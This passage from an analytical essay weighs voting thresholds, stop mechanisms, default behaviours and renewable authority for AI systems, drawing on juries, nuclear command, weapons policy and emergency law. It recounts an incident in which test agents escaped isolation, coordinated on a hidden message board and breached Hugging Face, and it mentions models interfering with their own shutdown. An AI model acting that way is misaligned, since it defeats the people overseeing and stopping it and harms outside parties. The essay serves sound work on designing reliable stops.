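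Suppose all seven officials must approve an action before it starts, good and bad actions are equally common, and each official's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. One official has evidence against the action. If the other six approve based on their own evidence, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by four, and the one official's contrary evidence divides them by four. The odds are then 4⁶/4, or 1,024 to one. The official should approve even if a wrongful start is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

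If all the officials always approved, their votes would carry no information, and each would do better to follow the evidence. The model settles in between, with officials who have unfavourable evidence approving anyway with some probability σ. An official then approves a good action with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2σ and a bad one with probability b = 0.2 + 0.8σ. The value of σ is the one at which an official with unfavourable evidence is indifferent between the two votes:

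(a/b)⁶ × ¼ = R,

where R is the ratio of stakes from the previous section. When good and bad actions are equally common, R is how many times worse a wrongful start is than a wrongful refusal. Solving the equation gives σ = 0.34 if R is 10 and σ = 0.68 if R is 1. A bad action starts with probability b⁷, and the officials refuse a good one with probability 1 − a⁷.

| Rule and manner of voting | Bad actions started | Good actions refused |
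|---|---|---|
| 7-of-7, on own evidence | 0.001% | 79% |
| 7-of-7, strategic, R = 10 | 0.50% | 63% |
| 7-of-7, strategic, R = 1 | 12.5% | 37% |
| 5-of-7, on own evidence | 0.47% | 14.8% |
| 4-of-7, on own evidence | 3.3% | 3.3% |

If R is 10, moving from 5-of-7 to unanimity does not reduce wrongful starts, and it makes the officials refuse about four times as many good actions. If R is 1, unanimity starts nearly four times as many bad actions as a simple majority does. More approvers make this worse. The 12.5% figure for seven officials would be 7.9% with three. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise find that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with jury size.

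Under a well-chosen threshold, the same reasoning gives officials no reason to vote against their evidence. Under a 5-of-7 rule, an official's vote matters only if exactly four of the other six approve. An official with unfavourable evidence then counts four judgments for the action and three against, which makes the odds four to one in its favour. If R is 10, those odds are too low, and the official votes no, as the evidence suggests. Officials vote with their evidence for any R between 4 and 64, which is also the range in which 5-of-7 is the best rule. Under unanimity, they do so only if R is between 1,024 and 16,384. Strategic approval is therefore a danger when a rule requires more caution than officials think the stakes justify.

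Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave each subject private, imperfect information about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. They varied the group size (three or six), whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' verdicts fit the theory less well, because unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule did.

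These two findings are compatible because unanimity multiplies the officials' probabilities of approving, so small departures from the theory have large effects. In the example with R equal to 1, if officials with unfavourable evidence approve half the time instead of 68% of the time, the share of bad actions that are started falls from 12.5% to 2.8%, slightly below the figure for a simple majority. The officials still refuse 52% of good actions. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a vote under unanimity reflects what the voter found, but much less reason to expect more wrongful starts.

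The basic model also leaves out discussion. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. If officials with the same aims honestly share their evidence before voting, they can all vote on the combined evidence instead of guessing what the others know. This is a good reason to have officials record their judgments separately, discuss them, and then vote. Discussion won't solve the problem if one official is a saboteur or if officials disagree about the stakes, because they then have reasons to misreport what they found.

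### What a separate stop adds

Under a 7-of-7 start rule, any approver can already block the action by refusing. Giving each approver the power to stop it after it starts is therefore redundant, at least until they learn something new.

If any one of seven officials can stop an action, continuing it requires unanimous consent, which can override a lower start threshold. If officials stop every action they have evidence against, an action continues only when all seven have favourable evidence, which happens for 21% of good actions. The other 79% are blocked, compared with 14.8% under a 5-of-7 start rule alone. The start threshold therefore has an effect only if officials who lost the vote accept the result until something changes.

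A separate stop is valuable because circumstances can change after the start vote. If a fault arises on one day in a thousand, as assumed in the previous section, the chance of at least one fault during a 30-day operation is 3%. Officials voting on the first day could not have detected it, however many took part. New evidence about the original decision may also arrive, such as proof that the charity's accounts belong to somebody else with the same name. A stop adds almost nothing to the start vote for a bank transfer that completes in a second, but it adds more the longer an action runs and the faster its circumstances change.

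Developers seem to make a similar adjustment as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found that they learn more from watching the agent work than from reading its requests in advance. Relying on interruption is reasonable when they can undo a mistake, but it would be reckless for an irreversible action. Officials who know that anyone can stop an action later may also approve it with less care, which is the kind of risk Sagan described.

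Refusing to start an action leaves things as they were, but a stop may come after the system has frozen 25 of the 40 accounts and the owners of the other 15 have heard about it. By then, withdrawing the authorisation may not help. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, an operator can revoke an execution grant only until the agent uses it, so halting a running task requires a different mechanism.

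## How a stop order takes effect on a running AI system

Suppose the account-freezing system is halfway through its list when one of the seven officials notices that it has matched the wrong people. Under a 1-of-7 rule, that official alone can order a stop. But by then the system may have passed some of its work to other agents, queued instructions to run overnight and sent requests to a dozen banks. The order prevents that work only if it reaches the agents, the queue and the banks in time.

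### Why refusing new requests is not enough

A stop has five stages. First, someone notices a problem and gives the order. The system then checks that the order comes from someone authorized to give it, because otherwise anyone who can forge a message could halt the system. Next, the order goes to every copy of the system and to every sub-agent (an agent that another agent launched to do part of a task). Each of them cancels its pending operations. Finally, the system comes to rest, with no operations left that could still take effect.

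The simplest way to stop an AI agent is to refuse its new requests and revoke any execution grants it has not yet used. This does not stop work that other organisations have already accepted. If a bank accepts an instruction to freeze an account at 4 pm and processes it at midnight, refusing the agent's new requests at 5 pm won't prevent the freeze.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why several other common measures also fall short. Under MCP and A2A, two protocols for agents, cancelling a task is only a request, and the other side can acknowledge it while the underlying work continues. Shutting down the agent's program doesn't stop jobs it has already given to other programs. Revoking the agent's password or access token blocks that credential, but the agent may have already used it to obtain another, or a bank may have accepted an operation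 and won't check the credential again.

They give an example in which all three measures fail together. An agent places a message in another provider's queue and reserves an operation there. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the program has ended, but the other provider's software can still pick up the message and complete the operation.

Stopping agents is harder when they belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation can reach every agent in a system it runs alone, but not every agent in a system that includes other organisations' agents. If the freezing system asks a bank's own agent to look for linked accounts, the officials can stop their own agent but can only ask the bank to stop the bank's.

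An agent may also keep running after its model is switched off. In USA Today, the law professor Thinh Nguyen describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its memory and connects it to the outside world. If one company switches off its model, the harness can switch to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true of an agent whose harness nobody can find, but it is too pessimistic for a government system that acts through known institutions. If every bank rejects the freezing system's instructions, the system can't freeze any accounts, whichever model it uses.

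### How to tell that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang also put the barrier where the effects occur. They aim for a state they call *quiescence*, which they define separately for each authorisation. Work under an authorisation is quiescent when every place where it could take effect has a barrier against it, nothing gets past those barriers, and the operator has accounted for every operation that was open when the stop began or got in before the barriers went up.

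Computers may still be running after a system reaches quiescence, and quiescence doesn't undo what the system has already done. An agent that works for two departments can continue working for one after the other withdraws its authorisation, but only if the remaining department's authorisation is sufficient by itself and the system formally transfers the work to that department. Otherwise, work that one department had stopped could continue under the other's name.

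To stop the freezing system by their method, the operator would first make a *cut*, which permanently retires the officials' approval so that nobody can create new permissions from it. Existing permissions still work at this stage. Each bank then installs a *fence*, a rule that rejects any instruction based on the retired approval. In close cases, the bank checks its own log. If it accepted the instruction before the fence went up, the instruction stands and the bank issues a receipt for it; otherwise it fails.

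The operator must also account for messages in transit. A sender's outbox and a receiver's inbox can both be empty while a message is on its way between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, which the operator matches with exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.

A separate program then checks the evidence and returns one of three verdicts on the work: quiescent, not quiescent (it found something still live), or indeterminate (evidence is missing). If one bank never replies, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the officials wait, because a bank that has lost its connection may still be processing instructions.

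Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases. In the main comparison, a program had already scheduled an operation when the stop began. The operation still took effect in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. It did not take effect in either case with both a cut and a fence. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program using outdated information. All 17 cases came out as predicted, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

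These results show that the logic works in cases the researchers designed themselves. The tests ran locally, involved no outside service, and did not measure how long a real stop would take. The method also requires a complete list of the places where the system can act, and each one has to cooperate. A government could probably meet both conditions for freezing orders sent to licensed banks, but would struggle to meet them for an agent that browses the open internet.

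### Stopping at once or under control

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and the table gives their counterparts for AI systems. Cutting a machine's power removes its ability to act, but an AI system's queued instructions and delegated permissions survive when its servers are switched off. The closest counterpart of power is therefore the authority to act.

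| Category | Machine | AI system | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Block all instructions and revoke all access at once | Operations left half finished |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut power | Take no new work, finish or reverse current work, then revoke access | Further harm while winding down |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep power on | Pause, but keep access and memory | The system can still act if the pause fails |

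A category 0 stop might leave some accounts frozen without the notice that tells their owners how to appeal. A category 1 stop would send those notices, or lift the freezes, before revoking the system's access. Ambulance dispatch needs something like category 1, in which the system finishes the calls it is handling while new calls go to human dispatchers. Category 2 suits a short pause to check a suspicious result, because the system can resume without rebuilding its work.

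The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. The same restriction seems right for AI systems, because pausing a system without removing its access does little to protect against an intruder who controls it. Category 1 has a weaker form of this problem, since it relies on the system to behave while it winds down. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, so stopping a system should not depend on the model's cooperation.

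An organisation can combine different kinds of stop. For example, it could immediately cut off the freezing system's access to banks but keep its memory and logs intact for investigators. It is better to decide in advance which kind of stop applies to which operation, because an official who has just noticed a fault has little time to choose.

### Delay and the point of no return

Every operation has a last moment at which a stop can still prevent it. Zhu and Wang place it at the point after which the effect can proceed without another authorisation decision. This can be well before the effect itself. If a bank accepts an instruction at 4 pm to freeze an account and carries it out at midnight without checking again, the last moment to stop it is 4 pm. If the bank checks the authorisation again at midnight, officials have eight more hours to stop the freeze. They can still lift it after midnight,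 but this won't recover a contract that the account holder lost because a payment bounced.

An organisation can create such an interval on purpose by making every instruction wait before it takes effect. Suppose a faulty system sends r wrong instructions per minute, and L minutes pass between the start of the fault and the moment when the banks begin to reject them. Each instruction waits D minutes. An instruction sent t minutes after the fault begins would take effect at t + D, so it gets through only if t + D is less than L. The number of wrong freezes is therefore

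r × (L − D), or zero if D is at least as long as L.

Suppose the system in the example sends two wrong instructions a minute. An official takes 20 minutes on average to notice the fault, 10 to decide and 1 to prove their identity, and the order takes 4 minutes to reach every bank. L is then 35 minutes on average, and 70 wrong freezes take effect if there is no delay. If a 2-of-7 rule adds 15 minutes for finding and persuading a second official, L rises to 50 minutes and the number of wrong freezes to 100.

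The time needed to notice a fault varies. The table is based on the assumption that it has the same average of 20 minutes, and that an official is equally likely to notice the fault in each minute that it remains unnoticed.

| Mandatory delay | No wrong freeze takes effect, 1-of-7 | No wrong freeze takes effect, 2-of-7 | Average wrong freezes, 1-of-7 | Average wrong freezes, 2-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
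| None | 0% | 0% | 70 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 53% | 0% | 19 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 89% | 78% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 2 hours | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Requiring a second vote adds 30 wrong freezes with no delay, but only about 0.2 with a two-hour delay. Two votes with a two-hour delay also prevent far more wrong freezes than one vote with a one-hour delay. The delay matters more here than the threshold, and it makes a higher stop threshold practical, which is useful because a second vote makes mistaken halts much rarer.

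Like the safety distance on a power press, the delay has to match the time a stop really takes, including the time people need to notice a fault. If officials needed a day on average instead of 20 minutes, a two-hour delay would have only a 7% chance of preventing every wrong freeze under the 1-of-7 rule.

The obvious drawback of a mandatory delay is that a real terrorist network could empty its accounts in two hours. The government can reduce this risk by delaying only the steps that are hardest to reverse. For instance, it might freeze an account immediately but wait several days before confiscating the money. When waiting itself causes the harm, as with ambulances, a delay doesn't help, and the system needs better checks before it acts.

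### Stopping the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. The times in the table come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
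|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. On-call staff advise that stopping it is not required. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
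| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active tests. |
| 20 July | Staff block new runs of the test and find evidence linking the agents to the break-in. |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work using the main model's family shut down. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Staff shut down another version of the model that they have only just identified. |

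The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. Even a mandatory five-hour delay would have been too short to contain them.

Staff also had more to do after stopping the test. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Any of these might have remained useful to an agent that was still running. The last known version of the model stopped ten days after the alert, and six days after the reports that the whole family was shut down. Without the complete list that Zhu and Wang require, OpenAI could not have known on 23 July whether the shutdown was complete.

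Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why those runs ended, but they ended a week before OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests in response to the second alert. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so the timeline of that response comes from OpenAI's own account.

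Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to stop them, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and according to OpenAI it had replaced at least two before OpenAI contacted it about them. Replacing credentials could shut the agents out of Hugging Face's systems, but it couldn't end programs running on OpenAI's computers.

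OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload. It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgment in hindsight, and an alert is only the first stage of a stop. The test continued after the 27 June alert, which came two weeks before the breach.

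### Whether people use their power to stop

The staff who investigated the 27 June alert had already linked the activity to the test and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and a route into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs during this period and failed to act on them. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 5 July, by contrast, staff took the software store offline the same day. By then they had evidence that the agents had administrator access, and the store had already failed, so taking it offline interrupted much less work.

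There is good reason to expect people to fail to use a power to stop, though one incident can't show how often this happens. In USA Today, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND notes that shutting off a data centre stops everything running there, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argues that it may never be rational for the people in charge of the switch to use it if they are not liable for the harm from leaving it alone.

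This effect could be strong. Suppose a missed stop is ten times as bad for the public as a wrongful one. An official who cares only about the public should stop the system whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Now suppose a wrongful stop would hurt the official's career ten times as much as a missed one. An official who cares only about their career will wait until the chance is above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

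This reluctance makes a low stop threshold less effective. The earlier calculations assumed that every official who noticed a real fault would vote to stop. If only half of those who notice do so, each official's chance of voting to stop falls from 60% to 30%. The chance of a missed stop rises from 0.16% to 8.2% under a 1-of-7 rule, and from 1.9% to 33% under a 2-of-7 rule. Willing officials under the 2-of-7 rule would miss fewer faults than reluctant ones under the 1-of-7 rule, so an organisation may gain more from protecting people who stop a system in good faith than from lowering the threshold.

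Vermeer also argues that whoever uses a kill switch needs to act quickly and be fairly sure that it is necessary, and that this is harder for government staff than for the company operating the model. The people best placed to stop a system quickly may therefore be those with the most to lose from stopping it. (Who may legally order a stop is a separate question.)

Factories have dealt with a similar reluctance by making the first step less drastic. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops unless the leader has cleared the problem. The worker doesn't have to be certain or take sole responsibility for stopping the line.

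OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for severe alerts. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they may end the experiment. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, a 27 June alert would probably have led to a pause, since the staff had found that the activity was real. Even if everyone meets both targets, an hour can pass before staff have to pause the work, and the order must then reach every agent. The rule will also cause more mistaken halts, because half an hour of uncertainty is now enough to stop the work.

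## What happens when no one decides

Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, work pauses by default. If an organisation doesn't choose a default, its systems will still do something when the people in charge are asleep, cut off or unable to agree, and that becomes the default. In the seven-official example, requiring five officials to start and one to stop doesn't determine what the freezing system does at 3 am after the network fails.

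### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s, US Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's nuclear bombers, feared that a Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. It could save them by launching at the first warning, but first warnings are often wrong. It therefore adopted a procedure it called "fail safe". Bombers could take off on an uncertain warning and fly towards their targets, but only as far as a set point outside Soviet airspace. Crews continued past that point only if they received a second, confirming order, and turned back if they heard nothing.

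The procedure divided the start into a reversible step and an irreversible one. Take-off could be easy to order because a bomber can return. Flying past the set point required a positive order, so a broken radio or a dead commander had the same result as a decision not to attack.

A recall rule, under which crews attack unless somebody calls them back, would have been far more dangerous. Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 1% chance of radio failure. Under a recall rule, the chance that at least one bomber misses the recall and attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Under a go-order rule, a broken radio can't cause an attack. In a real war, though, about one bomber in a hundred would miss the go order and fail to attack.

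The procedure did not protect against a mistaken or forged go order. It also would have let an enemy turn the whole force around by jamming every radio.

### Weapons that lose contact

Armed drones and other autonomous weapons raise the same problem. The main US policy on them is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in 2023. Both versions define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

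The 2012 version has an explicit lost-contact rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications fail or degrade, the weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The rule blocks attacks only on new targets, so a drone may still attack a target that its operator chose before the link failed.

The 2023 version drops this rule. It lists degraded communications as one possible cause of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in general. Its nearest equivalent applies when a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. The weapon must then end the attack or get more operator input before continuing. Without a communications link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

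However, a weapon that loses contact within its limits may keep operating. If a commander allows two hours in a certain area and the link fails after 20 minutes, the weapon could go on selecting targets for another 100 minutes. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the geographic limit is new, and that the department therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. These limits cap how much a weapon can do after contact fails, but they don't make it stop as soon as the link is lost.

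Dropping the explicit rule probably changed less than it seems. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could already approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to choose its own targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior review.

Another change in 2023 made lost contact more important. The earlier directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles without senior review, but Scharre explains that it required people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 directive extends the exemption from senior review to weapons away from the people they defend and to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. If the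 weapon is far from its operators, their order to stop has to travel over a link that an enemy may be jamming.

Officials often describe a person who oversees an automated process as "on the loop" and one who plays no part in it as "off the loop" or "out of the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US military should abandon these labels, partly because they set no standard for how much a person must be involved. A broken communications link illustrates this problem, since it takes the operator of a remote weapon out of the loop without anyone deciding to remove them.

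The directive also sets a higher threshold for starting than for stopping. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. A trained operator must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version listed three officials who could request a waiver, joined by "and", while the 2023 version lists four, joined by "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can ask. On that reading, one official and the Deputy Secretary can together bypass reviews that otherwise require three approvals.

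A serious military argument against stopping whenever contact fails is that an enemy with enough jammers could then stop every drone. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) takes the opposite side, arguing for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It objects that the directive requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term or specifying who decides. It also criticises the removal of several references to "control", including one in a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A defence official said the department made that change for technical accuracy. The 2023 version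 still requires designers to guard against unauthorised interference.

The disagreement depends partly on what the weapon attacks. Limits on time and area seem a reasonable default for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because little else in the area will resemble a missile. They are a much weaker safeguard for a weapon that attacks people, since civilians may enter the area after the link fails.

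The directive may have changed again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

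### Retaliation without commanders

A fail-safe default gives an enemy a reason to attack the people who give the orders. If nuclear retaliation needs an order, an enemy can prevent it by killing everyone who could give that order. Suppose retaliation would harm the attacker ten times as much as a successful first strike would benefit it. The strike is then worthwhile to the attacker only if the chance of preventing retaliation is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. An attacker who could reliably destroy the other side's command might believe its chance was that high.

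Under a fail-deadly default, an enemy gains nothing by attacking the commanders, because their silence triggers retaliation. This deters only an enemy who knows about the default. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter but kept it secret. Some accounts say its purpose was instead to let Soviet leaders wait when they received a doubtful warning, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true.

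The fail-deadly default is risky because contact can fail without a war. Suppose the chance that a system wrongly concludes that its commanders are dead is one in 1,000 per year. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one such error is 3.9%, and each error could start a nuclear war. Anyone who could cut the lines, including a third country that wanted the other two to fight, could also start the war deliberately, without anyone approving a launch.

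Designers can reduce this danger by requiring several signs of an attack. By most accounts, Perimeter could launch only if leaders had activated it, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and the links to the military command had failed. Even then, a crew in a bunker made the final decision. If each of two signs has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error each year and the errors are independent, the chance that both go wrong in the same year is one in a million. But the problem of shared causes applies here too, since a large earthquake could cut the lines and set off the sensors together.

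A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". The rule covered ending nuclear use as well as starting it. An AI system that fired nuclear weapons because it had lost contact with the president would seem to violate it.

Few civilian functions need a fail-deadly default, but a designer could create one by accident. If the freezing system froze every account on its watch list whenever it lost contact, in case terrorists had caused the outage, a cut cable would freeze the accounts of thousands of people whom no official had reviewed.

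### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Whether a system can stop safely depends on its situation at the time. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier pushes the engines to full power at touchdown, so that the aircraft is moving fast enough to take off again if the wires on the deck fail to catch it. Cutting the power would be safe on a long runway, but on a carrier the aircraft would fall into the sea if it missed the wires.

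The right default also depends on which harm the designer fears. When the power fails, an electrically locked office door should unlock so that people can escape a fire, but a vault door should stay locked so that thieves can't get in.

Some services have no safe way to stop, so they need a fail-operational default, which keeps them running after a fault. In the aircraft systems with three identical units, a second fault can make the two remaining units disagree. The system can't determine which is right, so it is designed to disconnect and leave the pilot to fly.

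An AI system for dispatching ambulances could follow a similar plan. If it lost contact with its overseers, it would keep sending the nearest free ambulance to each call but stop more ambitious actions, such as moving ambulances between districts or changing the rules for prioritizing calls. If it then began to give contradictory results, it would hand over to human dispatchers. Suppose 60 calls arrive an hour and the dispatchers can handle 40. After half an hour, ten callers would be waiting, compared with 30 if the system had stopped without handing over. The plan works only if the dispatchers are on duty, have kept up their skills, and have telephones that don't run on the network that failed.

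A system with a fail-operational default also has to keep running when somebody cuts the link on purpose. A conspirator who controls the dispatch system could therefore isolate it from its overseers, knowing it would carry on. Reducing the system's functions after it loses contact limits what the conspirator gains. The table compares the defaults on this point, including authority that lapses unless somebody renews it.

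| Default | After contact fails | What an enemy gains by cutting contact | Result of an accidental loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system moves to its least harmful state, often by stopping | A stop without a vote | Lost service |
| Fail-deadly | The system carries out the action | A start without a vote | A wrongful start, possibly irreversible |
| Fail-operational | Essential work continues | Freedom from new orders, including stop orders | Little, if the fallback works |
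| Lapse unless renewed | The system runs until its authority expires | Freedom from orders until then, and a stop afterwards | Nothing at first, then lost service |

### Authority that lapses unless officials renew it

An authorisation with an expiry time lets a system keep running through a short outage but not a long one. The officials have to choose how often to renew it and how many of them must agree. Suppose they renew the freezing system's authority every six hours for 30 days, which takes 120 renewals. Suppose also that each of the seven officials is available at any given renewal with probability 0.9, independently of the others and of earlier renewals, and that everyone available agrees to continue.

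If three must renew, the authority lapses when at least five of the seven are unavailable. This has a probability of 0.018% per renewal, so the chance of at least one lapse in the month's 120 renewals is 1 − (1 − 0.00018)¹²⁰, or about 2%. If five must renew, three absences are enough to cause a lapse. The probability rises to 2.6% per renewal and about 96% for the month. After starting the system on five votes, the officials would lose it an average of three times that month because too few of them were available to renew.

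Renewing less often reduces accidental lapses but lets the system run for longer after it loses contact.

| Renewal every | Longest run after contact fails | Accidental lapse within 30 days, 3-of-7 | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 2.1% | 28% | 96% |
| Day | 1 day | 0.5% | 7.9% | 54% |
| Week | 1 week | 0.07% | 1.1% | 9.9% |

The previous section's faulty system sent two wrong instructions a minute. If it lost contact just after a renewal, it could send up to 720 more under six-hour renewal and about 20,000 under weekly renewal.

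A low renewal threshold lets a smaller group keep the system running, even though it looks attractive in the table. On the earlier figures, an enemy is about 600 times as likely to control the three officials needed under a 3-of-7 rule as the five needed under a 5-of-7 rule. A separate stop threshold of one or two votes would limit this danger, as long as the stop order can reach the system.

Officials can also stop an operation by not renewing it. Under a 5-of-7 renewal rule, any three officials can end the operation by doing nothing, whatever the formal stop threshold is. This works even when the network is down, and it requires no message that a saboteur could intercept.

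A grace period can make the higher threshold practical. Suppose that after a missed 5-of-7 renewal, the officials get one more attempt before the authority lapses, and each official's availability for it is independent of the first attempt. The chance of a lapse within 30 days then falls from 96% to 7.6%. The drawback is that the system runs somewhat longer after it loses contact.

All these figures get worse when officials are unavailable for the same reason. If a tenth of each official's unavailability comes from something that affects all seven, such as a network failure in their building, there is a 1% chance at each renewal that none of them can act. The chance of an accidental lapse under the 3-of-7 rule then rises from 2% to about 70%. A second attempt an hour later helps little if the network is still down, so at least some officials need another way to reach the system.

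People also tire of renewing. The software developers described earlier clicked through familiar prompts, and 120 renewals a month, a quarter or more of them at night, would probably become just as automatic. If an official renews without looking, the system once again continues unless somebody objects. Daily renewal with a real review is likely to be safer than renewal every six hours without one, at least if mistaken freezes are easy to lift.

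### When approvers don't answer

Under most approval rules, a request to start something is in effect refused if no one answers it, which is fail-safe if refusing does no harm. The US military recently decided that refusing can do harm when the request involves systems that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of these systems. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. A rejection needs a signed explanation, and commanders have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

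The memorandum doesn't treat silence as consent. If it did, conspirators could start an action by keeping the approvers from meeting. Escalation avoids this because someone must still approve the action, and it alerts a person with more authority that no one has. The memorandum also tells approvers to issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system while the longer-term paperwork continues. A temporary approval that nobody follows up should lapse.

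Expiry promotes caution only if the thing that expires is a permission. The Department of Defense wrote an expiry date into its 2012 directive, which would have lapsed on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued it or certified that it was current. Human Rights Watch notes that the department reissued it in 2017 without substantive change. Had the department let it lapse, the weapons would have remained and the special reviews would have gone. (The expiry of a pause on an AI system raises the same problem.)

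### Emergencies that continue unless Congress acts

US law on emergency powers shows why it matters who can renew them. When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, a president can declare an emergency alone and so gain special powers from many other laws. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice, so the person who gains the powers also decides whether to keep them.

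The original Act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers but does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed this option in 1983 in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. The government had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, and the House of Representatives had used a similar power to cancel the suspension by its own vote. The Court ruled that such an action is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto.

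The ruling also meant that Congress could no longer use a concurrent resolution to end an emergency under the Emergencies Act, because such a resolution does not go to the president for signature. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, the votes needed to end an emergency against the president's wishes therefore rose from 218 to 290 in the House and from 51 to 67 in the Senate, so a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going.

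President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019 tested the new rule. The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two thirds. Under the original Act, the first two votes would have ended the emergency.

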